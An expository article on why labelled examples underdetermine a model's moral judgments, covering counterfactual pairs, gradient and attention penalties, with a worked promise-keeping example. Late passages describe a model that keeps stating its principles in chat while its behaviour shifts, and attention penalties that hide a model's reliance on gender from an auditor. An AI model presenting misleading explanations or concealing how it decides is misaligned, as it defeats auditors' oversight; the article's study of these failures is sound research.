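# Constraining how models generalize moral judgments: counterfactual data, feature penalties, explanations and invariance

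## Why do labelled examples leave a model's moral judgments open?

A moral classifier is a computer model that takes a description of a case and returns a moral verdict, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". It is a mathematical function that assigns each description exactly one verdict. Instead of writing this function out, its builders collect training data, which are cases that people have already judged, each labelled with its verdict. They then run a learning algorithm that adjusts the model until its verdicts match the labels, and rely on the model for cases that nobody labelled. This step from labelled cases to new ones is called moral generalization, and it is a problem because many different functions match the same labels.

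The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces early work on classifying moral judgments to the ETHICS benchmark of 2020, which tested whether models such as GPT-3 could predict people's responses to moral cases, and to Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments. Most of those judgments came from educated crowd workers in the United States, which raises a separate question about whose views they represent. Delphi handled small changes of context better than the models in the ETHICS study, but 1.75 million labels is still few compared with the number of possible cases. If thirty yes/no facts could affect a verdict, they would combine into just over a billion cases, and Delphi's labels would cover at most 0.16 percent of them. A general-purpose language model faces the same shortage of labelled examples whenever a user asks it whether somebody acted wrongly.

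### A case with five features

Someone fails to do what another person asked. Suppose that five yes/no features describe such a case completely:

- P: the person had promised to do it.
- D: the asker used deceit to get the promise, or to try to get it.
- H: doing it would cause serious harm.
- R: the asker's ethnicity (two groups, for simplicity).
- W: the wording of the exchange was formal.

Five features give 2^5 = 32 cases. A classifier marks the failure "wrong" or "not wrong" in each, so there are 2^32 possible classifiers, just under 4.3 billion.

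Suppose we label eight of the 32 possible cases, covering every combination of P and D with an asker from each ethnic group, all without serious harm and in informal wording. We label the failure wrong if there was a promise and no deceit, and not wrong otherwise. Few people would dispute these labels. They leave the other 24 verdicts open, so 2^24 functions, or 16,777,216, match them perfectly.

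Some of those functions are appalling. One matches all eight labels but, when the wording is formal, classes a broken promise as wrong only if it was made to a member of one ethnic group. The labelled cases include both groups, which rules out discrimination in those eight cases but not in the other 24. Only 4,096 of the 16.8 million functions treat the two groups alike in all 32 cases.

A vote among the surviving functions would not help either. On any unlabelled case, exactly half of them return "wrong" and half "not wrong", because each unlabelled case can take either label regardless of the labels given to the others. Tom Mitchell's 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* drew the general conclusion that a learner relying only on agreement with its training examples can do no more than repeat the labels it has seen. To judge a new case, it needs some other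 basis for preferring one function to another. Mitchell called any such basis a bias, without implying prejudice, and it is now usually called inductive bias. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture, the training procedure, the random starting values and whatever the network learned earlier.

The count of 16.8 million measures how little the labels rule out, not how likely a real network is to learn the discriminatory function, because no real network draws from the 16.8 million at random. Many learners are biased towards simple rules, and the simplest rule that fits the eight labels is "failure is wrong when there was a promise and no deceit". This rule ignores harm. Suppose Ana honestly promises Ben her car for the evening, Ben turns up drunk, and Ana keeps the keys. By this rule, Ana acted wrongly. An inductive bias will always produce some verdict on a new case, but whether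 the verdict is good depends on whether the bias happens to suit morality.

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence on which biases language models bring to moral cases. It studies versions of Mistral and Llama 3 fine-tuned on moral judgments (fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower task). For each test situation, the researchers identified the ten training examples that most supported the model's generalization and counted how many fell under the same moral foundation, a broad kind of moral concern such as care or fairness. They concluded that the models still generalize mainly by similarity of meaning. If so, Ana's case is risky for such a model, because a drunk friend's request for a promised car reads much like a sober friend's.

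### Equal scores, different models

Developers usually set aside some labelled cases at random, train the model on the rest, and trust it if it scores well on the held-out cases. This test would not help in the promise example, because the held-out cases would also be informal and harmless.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its current name. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This causes harm when those models give different answers on new cases. They distinguish it from a more familiar failure, in which a spurious feature (one that predicts the label in the training data without determining the correct answer) is so informative that the best-scoring model has to use it. Their example is a skin-cancer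 classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. With that kind of failure, one would expect every well-trained model to go wrong in the same way. When the pipeline is underspecified, a good model may well be among the top scorers, but nothing in the training procedure favours it over a bad one with the same score.

To test this, they trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch on the same text. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They then fine-tuned each copy twenty times to score how similar two sentences are in meaning, again changing only the seed. All hundred models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ones.

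The researchers then stress-tested each model by having it rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and likewise for other occupations. A model that makes no use of gender should rate the two pairs as equally similar on average. The researchers measured how strongly the gap between the two ratings correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the models' accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

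Choosing the most accurate model would not have solved this, because accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender (a rank correlation of 0.21 on the similarity task and 0.08 on the pronoun task). Some models relied only lightly on the stereotype without scoring lower, and whether the developer got one depended on the random seed.

BERT is small by present standards, and size seems to matter. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of language models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the predictions of the larger models converged again, and faster the larger the models were, but those of the smaller models never did. This qualifies the BERT result, but it concerns word prediction in general, and even there agreement was less reliable for content words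 than for function words such as "the" and "of". Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that changing the seed when fine-tuning pretrained language models on standard benchmarks significantly changed both overall scores and predictions on individual test items.

In any case, agreement between seeds would only show that the pipeline reliably picks the same function, which could be the wrong one. An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the moral problem, because its rival functions correspond to rival principles. It is set in an invented world where a dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews, and can either follow a charter loosely based on egalitarian ideas, which never mentions cost, or maximize profit. The researchers wrote 8,192 demonstrations in which both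 policies lead to the same choice.

The models differed in their earlier training, which supplied the inductive bias that the demonstrations lacked. Before the demonstrations, one copy of GLM-4.5-Air (a model of about 110 billion parameters) trained on 190 million tokens, or word fragments, from documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. Another copy trained on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on the same demonstrations. On new cases where the two policies conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the second took the profitable option 92 percent of the time.

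This bias was easy to dislodge. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2 percent, with cases in which the policies conflict and the opposing one wins. The charter copy's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent, and the profit copy's rate of taking the profit fell from 92 to 46 percent. In chat, the charter copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would not have noticed the change. Another run resembles Ana's case. When the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, the model that had read about the charter followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not, so it still got nearly half of those cases wrong.

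These figures warrant some caution because the world is artificial and most conditions rest on a single training run. But the size of the 2 percent effect suggests that a few labels can strongly influence which function a model learns if they fall exactly where the candidate functions disagree.

### Why not write the right function down?

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues for the uncodifiability thesis, that nobody can state morality in general principles that yield correct verdicts when applied without further moral judgment. He holds that however subtle and thoughtful the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes its author as wrong. This can happen even if the author has not changed their mind, because the outlook the code was meant to capture did not fit into a universal formula. If morality could be codified, underspecification would be manageable,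 because developers could discard every function that breaks the principles, or skip the examples and program the principles directly.

McDowell presents this as the view anyone would hold without a certain prejudice, not as a proof. The prejudice is that consistent judgment must come from following a rule that someone could formulate, and most of his effort goes into removing it. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit both the right rule and this strange continuation. Any finite run of correct behaviour fits more than one continuation, even in arithmetic, where the rule can be stated.

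This has the same logical structure as underspecification, but McDowell does not draw a sceptical conclusion from it. He thinks people are right to be confident that a normal pupil will continue the series with 1002. In his view, this confidence rests on a common human nature and a shared way of life, which lead people to find the same things similar. Moral teaching depends on the same background. A child sees what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and then handles new situations without having been given a complete principle.

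If McDowell is right, no complete code can pick out the correct function, so moral training must consist of examples and rough generalizations. These leave the function underspecified, and the learner has to supply the rest. Children draw on what they share with their teachers, but a model draws on its inductive bias, which isn't guaranteed to match. In McDowell's essay, nobody seriously expects a learner to continue from the examples in a strange way, yet D'Amour and colleagues observed roughly this when a hundred models with nearly equal scores differed in how they handled gender. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has probably picked up some of the shared background, given how strongly prior documents steered the models that Baines and colleagues trained. But 164 examples can overturn that background, so it is much less secure than the one McDowell has in mind.

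The promise example is codifiable by construction, and anyone can write its correct function as a table of 32 rows. But McDowell is talking about real situations, which do not come with a list of five features.

### Narrowing the promise example

In the example, we can count how many functions different kinds of instruction rule out. The eight labels alone leave 16.8 million functions. Suppose the developer now declares ethnicity and formal wording irrelevant, so that cases differing only in R or W must receive the same verdict. The 32 cases then fall into eight groups of four, one for each combination of P, D and H, which allows 2^8 = 256 functions. The labels settle the verdicts for the four groups without harm, so 16 functions remain.

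No discriminatory functions remain. Declaring R and W irrelevant is enough on its own to cut the original 4.3 billion functions by a factor of about 16.8 million, whereas the eight labels alone cut them by a factor of 256. The declaration also makes half the labels redundant, since each case no longer needs a separate label for each ethnic group. But the developer had to know beforehand that R and W do not matter, and on one view (the relocation objection), choosing the irrelevant features just codifies morality in another place.

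The 16 remaining functions differ only on cases where doing what was asked would cause serious harm. If the developer adds Ana's case to the training data with the label "not wrong", one of the four open groups is settled and eight functions remain. One of these functions classifies Ana's failure as not wrong, but classifies a stranger's refusal to help with something dangerous as wrong, even though the stranger made no promise. Most people would feel that Ana's case settles the other three groups too, because if serious harm excuses breaking an honest promise, it should also excuse breaking a promise won by deceit or failing to do something one never promised. But to exclude the function that condemns the stranger, the developer needs another premise, for example that serious harm can excuse a failure but can never turn an innocent failure into a wrong one. With that premise, a single function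 remains, on which failure is wrong when there was a promise, no deceit and no serious harm. The premise is plausible, but it is a general moral claim that isn't contained in any of the labels. Holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, gives grounds for doubting claims of that form.

Suppose the developer never adds Ana's case and instead accepts an explanation of the eight labels, that only the promise and the deceit matter. The cases then fall into four groups, one for each combination of P and D. The labels already settle all four groups, so exactly one function remains. That function ignores serious harm and classifies Ana's keeping the keys as wrong. Checking the explanation against the training data would not expose the mistake, because the explanation fits every label there.

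Researchers have developed four ways to add information that the labels lack. Counterfactual pairs are two training cases that differ by one small edit, each with its own label, so that the data show whether the edit changes the verdict. Attribution penalties add a term to the training loss (the quantity minimized during training) that penalizes measured reliance on features someone has marked as irrelevant. Training on explanations gives the model verdicts together with written reasons why they are right. Invariance objectives reward a model for keeping its verdict the same when specified details of the case change, such as the asker's ethnicity.

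## What do counterfactual pairs teach a model about moral relevance?

An editor can turn Ana's case into a counterfactual pair by adding a version in which Ben arrives sober instead of drunk to collect the promised car. Ana would then be wrong to keep the keys, so the edit is label-changing and marks Ben's drunkenness as morally relevant. If the editor changes Ben's ethnicity instead, Ana has still done nothing wrong, so the edit is label-preserving and marks ethnicity as irrelevant to the case. This assumes that an editor can change someone's ethnicity and nothing else, which is open to dispute. Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that label-preserving edits keep a model from reacting to irrelevant changes, while label-changing edits keep it from missing relevant ones.

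Logically, though, a pair is only two labelled cases. The eight labelled cases of the promise example already include the sober version of Ana's case, so the pair adds one new label and halves the number of matching functions, as any other new label would. One pair with Ben's ethnicity swapped also doesn't show that ethnicity never matters. There are sixteen such pairs, one for each combination of the other four features, and a function could treat the two groups alike in fifteen of them and discriminate in the last. The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued against a similar inference in ethics, that if a feature makes a difference in one pair of cases, it must make the same difference everywhere.

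If pairs constrain a model more than other labels do, it must be because of how models learn. In a label-changing pair, everything the editor leaves alone appears once under each label, so it can't help predict the label within that pair. A model that relies on whatever predicts the labels then has to use the detail the editor changed.

### Rewriting film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, using a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They suggest treating a feature as spurious if changing it would leave the label correct. The word "horror" is spurious by this test, even if most horror films in the training data got bad reviews, because a horror film can also get a good review.

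Crowd workers were paid to rewrite each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One edit changed a film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. This produced 2,440 pairs, including 1,707 for training.

A small neural network trained on the 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3 percent of new originals correctly, but only 55.7 percent of rewritten ones, where guessing would get about 50. When the researchers trained it on originals and rewrites together, it classified 81.5 percent of originals and 92.0 percent of rewrites correctly. Doubling the number of originals instead raised its accuracy on rewrites to only 59.6 percent, so the larger training set does not explain the gain. BERT improved less on rewrites, from 82.2 percent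 when trained on originals alone to 95.1 percent when trained on both.

Simple word-counting models show where the improvement comes from. When trained on the original reviews, they treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each word appeared under both labels and stopped predicting either. Kaushik and colleagues also tested five types of model on other kinds of text: Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, models trained on the pairs did better than models trained on an equal number of original reviews.

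Two workers rewrote each review, and the words they changed overlapped by only about 25 percent on average. A review expresses its opinion in many places, and each worker picks some of them to edit. This is harmless if the edits together cover everything that matters, but Joshi and He show that it can backfire otherwise.

### When editors miss a relevant feature

Joshi and He work with a linear model, simple enough to solve exactly. Each case has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of numerical features:

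- Relevant features have an average of *y*μ<sub>r</sub>, both in training and afterwards.
- Spurious features have an average of *y*μ<sub>s</sub> in training, but this relationship can change later.

μ<sub>r</sub> and μ<sub>s</sub> are vectors with one number for each feature, and random noise with a variance of 1 is added to every feature. The model predicts *y* with a weighted sum of the features, using the weights that minimize the squared error on unlimited training data. If μ<sub>r</sub> and μ<sub>s</sub> both have length 1, the two groups predict the label equally well, and the weights are μ<sub>r</sub>/3 and μ<sub>s</sub>/3. The model relies on both groups equally because nothing in the data distinguishes them. A robust classifier, which ignores the spurious features, would have weights of μ<sub>r</sub>/2 and 0.

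Now suppose editors make a counterfactual version of every case. They shift the relevant features by −2*y*μ<sub>r</sub>, which moves their average from *y*μ<sub>r</sub> to −*y*μ<sub>r</sub>, and flip the label to −*y*. The relevant features match the new label, while the spurious ones keep their old values. Across originals and edits together, the spurious features average zero under both labels, so they no longer help predict the label. Their weight falls to 0, and the model becomes exactly the robust classifier. This works even if the editors don't know which features are spurious, as long as they leave those features unchanged.

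But the editors did need to edit every relevant feature. Suppose there are two sets of relevant features and the editors change only the first. The second set, like the spurious features, keeps its old values when the label flips. It therefore averages zero under both labels, and the model gives it a weight of 0. The data alone can't distinguish a relevant feature that nobody edits from a spurious one.

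Incomplete edits can be worse than having no pairs at all if the editors missed enough. Let *a* be the squared length of the part of μ<sub>r</sub> that belongs to the edited features. Because μ<sub>r</sub> has length 1, *a* is the edited share of the relevant signal. Joshi and He measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and the robust classifier's, on test cases where the spurious features no longer track the label. Their Proposition 1 states that incomplete edits produce a larger error than no edits if *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

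The paper's definitions seem to imply a lower threshold. The error works out to 1/6 without edits and (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)) with incomplete edits, and these are equal at *a* = 1/2. With either threshold, edits that cover too little of the relevant signal increase the error. If they cover 30 percent of it, for example, the error is about 0.27 with the pairs and 0.17 without them.

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn when it is wrong to treat someone harshly, and has editors write pairs that vary only consent. In one pair, a surgeon operates with or without the patient's agreement. In another, a researcher locks someone in a sleep laboratory overnight, and that person has either volunteered or refused. Consent predicts every label in these pairs. Everyone involved is innocent, so the labels never depend on desert, meaning what people deserve because of what they have done. A model could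 fit the pairs perfectly with the rule that harsh treatment is wrong unless the person agreed to it. That rule would make it wrong to imprison a convicted robber, because robbers do not agree to go to prison. Ordinary training cases would probably have included a few punished robbers, so replacing those cases with pairs about consent removes examples that could have corrected the model.

The developer can fix this by also writing pairs that vary desert, such as the same prison sentence for a guilty defendant and an innocent one. But the developer has to realize that desert is missing, which can't be seen from the pairs about consent. Joshi and He's model is also simpler than morality because each feature in it always pushes the verdict the same way. If holism about reasons is right, editors would need to vary consent and desert in combination, since consent might matter a lot in surgery and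 hardly at all in sentencing.

### Do real models have the same blind spot?

No one in this line of work has run the consent experiment, but Joshi and He tested the same mechanism on natural language inference. In this task, a model classifies whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis "the two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A model trained only on verb edits might learn to check verbs and ignore numbers.

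The researchers sorted existing pairs by type of edit and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five random seeds.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negations | Tested on deletions |
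|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Pairs made by inserting words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Pairs made by replacing words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Pairs made by replacing phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negations, as the linear model would predict. Training on pairs made by replacing phrases did much less damage, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with the others. When Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on text from other sources rose.

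The effect was weaker on a second task, answering yes/no questions about a passage, where the edits made up only 683 of 9,427 training examples. Pairs made by replacing words beat the baseline on every type of edit, and pairs made by adding or removing negations lost at most about three points on any type. The two tasks differ in other ways, but it seems plausible that a model keeps more of what it learned from ordinary cases when those cases still make up most of its training data.

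Editors' habits can also create new spurious features. In the language-inference pairs, editors often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "not", which made negation an even stronger sign of contradiction than in the original data. On test examples designed to make this shortcut fail, accuracy fell from 57.5 percent with ordinary training data to 49.6 percent with the pairs. People editing moral examples could easily do the same. If they usually make an act permissible by adding "with her permission", the model may learn to rely on the phrase and approve of an act done with permission obtained by blackmail.

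### Pairs against the same amount of ordinary data

Rewriting examples costs money, so a developer also needs to know whether that money would be better spent on new ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 8,300 language-inference examples that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. Of these, 1,700 were originals and the rest were edits. They compared this model with one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples and tested both on text from different sources.

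Adding edited examples to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples helped just as much. On the test for the negation shortcut, the model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on the originals alone. Huang and colleagues note that an edited example repeats most of its original's text. Their paired data had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data, and such variety may be part of what a model needs to generalize.

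This seems to conflict with the film-review results, where pairs beat equal amounts of ordinary data almost every time, but the tasks and models differ. On Amazon reviews, pairs improved the small network by 17 points and BERT by 5. In Joshi and He's language-inference tests, pairs made almost no difference for BERT (60.2 percent against 59.7) and hurt RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text (70.0 against 73.8). Pairs may therefore help most when a model has had little pretraining. If that pattern continued, present-day language models would gain even less from such edits, though these experiments are too old to establish this.

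The results are more encouraging for judgments closer to morality. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers for sexism and hate speech, replacing up to half of the ordinary training data with edited examples while keeping the total the same. They measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both classes equal weight. On posts from a different source than the training data, BERT's score rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On posts from the same source, it fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech. We would expect this pattern if the edits removed shortcuts that only worked in the original dataset. It would be a good trade for a moral classifier, which is meant to be used on cases unlike those in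 its dataset.

Edits that acted directly on what the classifier was meant to detect worked better than general-purpose ones such as adding a negation, especially for sexism. In 79 percent of the sexism pairs, the editor had changed a gender word. For example, one edit replaced "females" with "AI" in a sentence saying that females should not commentate on sport, and the sentence was no longer sexist. Changing a gender word can therefore change whether a remark is sexist, but changing Ben's gender should not change the judgment of whether Ana wronged him. An editor therefore has to decide which features are relevant for each question separately.

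### Counterfactual tests of moral classifiers

Moral datasets have used contrasting cases mainly to test models. The ETHICS benchmark groups some of its closely related cases and counts a group as correct only if the model gets every case right. A model that responds to the topic but misses the detail that changes the verdict therefore gets no credit.

Each entry in a second dataset, Moral Stories, contrasts a moral and an immoral action in the same situation. Crowd workers started from a social norm and wrote the situation, an intention, the two actions, and the consequences of each. The dataset's creators trained a classifier that reached 99.8 percent accuracy. To test how meaningful this accuracy was, Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, edited stories from the dataset and ran them through a copy of the classifier, which had scored 99.55 percent before the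 edits.

Some of the edits changed the correct label, and were as short as three to five words. In one story, a child gives cigarettes to her classmates, and Fitzgerald changed them to candy cigarettes. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.6 percent on 188 edits of this kind. It had been right about almost all of the original stories, so it would have scored close to zero if it had kept its old verdicts. The score therefore means that it changed its verdict in about half of the cases where it should have. It did worst on edits that changed an object, as with the cigarettes, where it changed its verdict in only 6 of 23 cases.

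The label-preserving edits gave mixed results. Fitzgerald used ChatGPT to swap the genders in some stories and replace the names in others with names common among ethnic minorities in New York. The classifier got all 324 of these right. This is only limited reassurance, because a classifier that was insensitive to small edits would also get them right, and this one missed about half of the small edits that should have changed the verdict. Misleading wording also lowered its accuracy, to 77 percent when Fitzgerald described an act in a way that pushed towards the wrong verdict, for instance by adding that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man over a parking space, and to 59 percent when the hints were subtler.

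So this classifier often overlooked changes that mattered and often responded to ones that did not, even though its accuracy on the original test was nearly 100 percent. The evidence is limited because it comes from a course project in which one person chose the edits and decided which of them changed the verdict, and some of the categories are tiny. Fitzgerald suggests that training on more edits to objects and wording would help, but did not try it. He also did not run these edits on Delphi, although its training data include both ETHICS and Moral Stories. He does describe a later system, ClarifyDelphi, which asks the user for missing context before it gives a verdict.

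### Training reward models on both kinds of pair

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on label-changing and label-preserving pairs together. Reward models score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, so a reward model may learn to reward length and formatting even when the content is poor.

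For each question, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, listed the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrote answers to make them better or worse in one attribute at a time. Each answer and its rewrite formed a label-changing pair, and the reward model learned to score the better version higher.

Label-preserving pairs are easy to get wrong. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, describe a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer likes the product. An editor reads a cheerful review, assumes that the reviewer likes the product, and writes a gloomy version with the same label. But the reviewer might have been a sarcastic person who hated the product and would have written in a neutral tone if they had liked it. Because the editor considered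 only the likelier explanation, the model learns to treat cheerful and gloomy reviews alike but may still treat neutral ones differently. Mouli and colleagues recommend that editors work from every likely context, not just the most likely one. Paraphrasing can fail in a different way because, as Srivastava and colleagues observe, a rewrite meant to change only the style can accidentally change the content.

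They avoided both problems by keeping the answers unchanged and swapping the question. For example, they could pair a question about volcanoes with two answers to a question about tax, one long with bullet points and one short. Both answers are useless there, so the researchers labelled such pairs as ties. If Δ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, the loss for a tie is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ converts a score difference into a probability. This loss is smallest when Δ is zero, so it penalizes a reward model that gives extra points for bullet points, without anyone having to list length or bullet points as spurious beforehand.

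On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way ranked 87.8 percent of answer pairs correctly, compared with 82.5 percent for an earlier method of making reward models robust. Most of the gain came from reasoning and safety, with safety rising from 74.7 to 87.1 percent. The model also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that kept the meaning the same, although it had not trained on them. Training on the label-changing pairs alone gave worse results than every version that added some form of tie, which supports using both kinds.

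Part of the gain may have come from the stronger model that wrote the edits. When the researchers used a weaker editor, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the lead over the earlier method shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points. That editor was still three times the size of the model being trained. The researchers also did not compare the pairs with an equal amount of new ordinary data. In language inference, pairs did poorly in that comparison.

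Srivastava and colleagues also argue theoretically that their method copes well with spurious features. In an idealized setting, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so a model could tolerate many of them. The setting is more realistic than Joshi and He's in one way, because the effect of one relevant attribute can depend on another. But it assumes that the edits isolate each relevant attribute in turn, so someone still has to know what all the relevant attributes are. In this experiment a language model supplied the list, which is fairly uncontroversial when the attributes are accuracy and relevance. If a developer used the same method for moral verdicts, whether desert joined consent on the list would depend on the language model's own moral judgments, which may be as underspecified as those of the model being trained.

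## Can a model be penalised out of using morally irrelevant features?

Counterfactual pairs use examples to show that a feature is irrelevant. With an attribution penalty, the developer marks the feature as irrelevant directly, and the loss increases with the model's measured reliance on it. This avoids the need to write edited cases, but the method works only if the measurement captures reliance, and researchers have found several ways for it to fail.

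### A penalty on gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measure reliance with the input gradient, which is the rate at which a model's output changes when one of its input numbers changes slightly. An annotator gives each training example a mask, with a 1 for every input the model should not use and a 0 for the rest. The loss is then:

label loss + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n,d</sub> (*A*<sub>nd</sub> · ∂/∂*x*<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ θ²

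Here *x*<sub>nd</sub> is input *d* of example *n*, *A*<sub>nd</sub> is its mask entry, and *p*<sub>nk</sub> is the model's probability for label *k*. The label loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last term is a standard one that keeps the weights θ small. The middle term squares the gradient where the mask is 1 and is zero elsewhere. Because every example has its own mask, the developer can forbid a feature in one case and allow it in another. Ross and colleagues wanted this because many features matter only in particular examples, and holists about reasons hold a similar view of moral features.

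λ<sub>1</sub> sets how much the gradients count compared with the labels. At zero, the model trains as usual. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the gradient and label terms are about equal in size, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. At much higher values, the labels hardly counted and the model did no better than guessing. Ross and colleagues advise against choosing λ<sub>1</sub> by accuracy on held-out data when those data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data.

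They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits. In each training image, they placed a small grey square in a random corner and made its shade depend on the digit, so a model could identify the digit from the square alone. In the test images, the shades were random. A small neural network trained without the penalty classified 99.6 percent of the training images correctly but only 55 percent of the test images. Training it with the penalty, with the mask covering the squares, raised test accuracy to about 96 percent, the level the same network reached on ordinary digit images.

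A second experiment is closer to underspecification, because Ross and colleagues made tiny coloured images that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised it for using the corners, it switched to the top row. This required masks marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 50 if every training batch included some of the masked images. So a fairly small number of annotations can determine which of two equally accurate functions a model learns, at least when the features are as easy to separate as pixels.

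Ross and colleagues also suggest a procedure for developers who don't know which features to forbid. They train a model, train another with a penalty on the features the first relied on most, and repeat. This produces several accurate models that rely on different features, and an expert picks the one whose features are the best reasons for its judgments.

The penalty can only push a feature's influence towards zero, but sometimes the feature should influence the model in a different way. Ross and colleagues mention a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. A penalty on asthma would remove this error, but it would also prevent the model from using asthma to raise its estimate of risk, as it should. Masks are also hard to specify for text, because a language model receives each word as a list of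 numbers that mean nothing individually, and a feature such as deceit may be spread over a whole paragraph.

### When a small gradient hides a large effect

A gradient penalty can miss the effect of swapping someone's ethnicity, because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a classifier receives the asker's ethnicity as *r*, which is 0 or 1, and computes the log odds of "wrong" (the logarithm of the probability of "wrong" divided by the probability of "not wrong") as 4 tanh(20(*r* − ½)). Changing *r* from 0 to 1 raises the probability of "wrong" from about 2 to 98 percent. Almost all of that rise happens around *r* = ½, where there are no cases. At 0 and 1 the slope is less than a millionth, so the gradient penalty would be practically zero even though the classifier decides entirely by ethnicity.

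*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses this weakness by penalizing the largest gradient found when varying the masked features within some distance of the training example. In the example above, a search that reached *r* = ½ would find a slope of 80, while one that stopped at 0.1 would still find almost nothing. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so they approximate it, for instance by random sampling. Their method made about 20 percent fewer errors than the best earlier methods, and it worked with masks on only a fifth of the training examples. The largest language model they tried was BERT.

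Another flaw in the original formula is that, with only two verdicts, the penalty disappears when the model is undecided, which is when an irrelevant detail could most easily change the verdict. If *p* is the probability of "wrong", the derivative of log *p* + log(1 − *p*) equals (1 − 2*p*) times the derivative of the log odds, so it is zero at *p* = ½.

### Lower attention with the same reliance

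Many language models compute attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much each word contributes to an average that the model uses for its answer. To test whether a high weight means that the model relies on the word, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added the penalty −λ log(1 − *a*) to the loss, where *a* is the total weight on a list of forbidden words. They wanted to show how a dishonest developer could fool an auditor, but an honest developer might add the same penalty in the hope of making a model fair.

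One of their tasks was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons to make gender even more informative. Their simplest model averaged the word representations directly. Without a penalty for attending to words that reveal gender, the model put 51.4 percent of its attention on them and was right 96.3 percent of the time. With the penalty, that share fell to 1.3 percent, but accuracy fell only to 96.2 percent. A model trained on biographies without the gender words reached 93.8 percent, so the penalized model must still have been using them.

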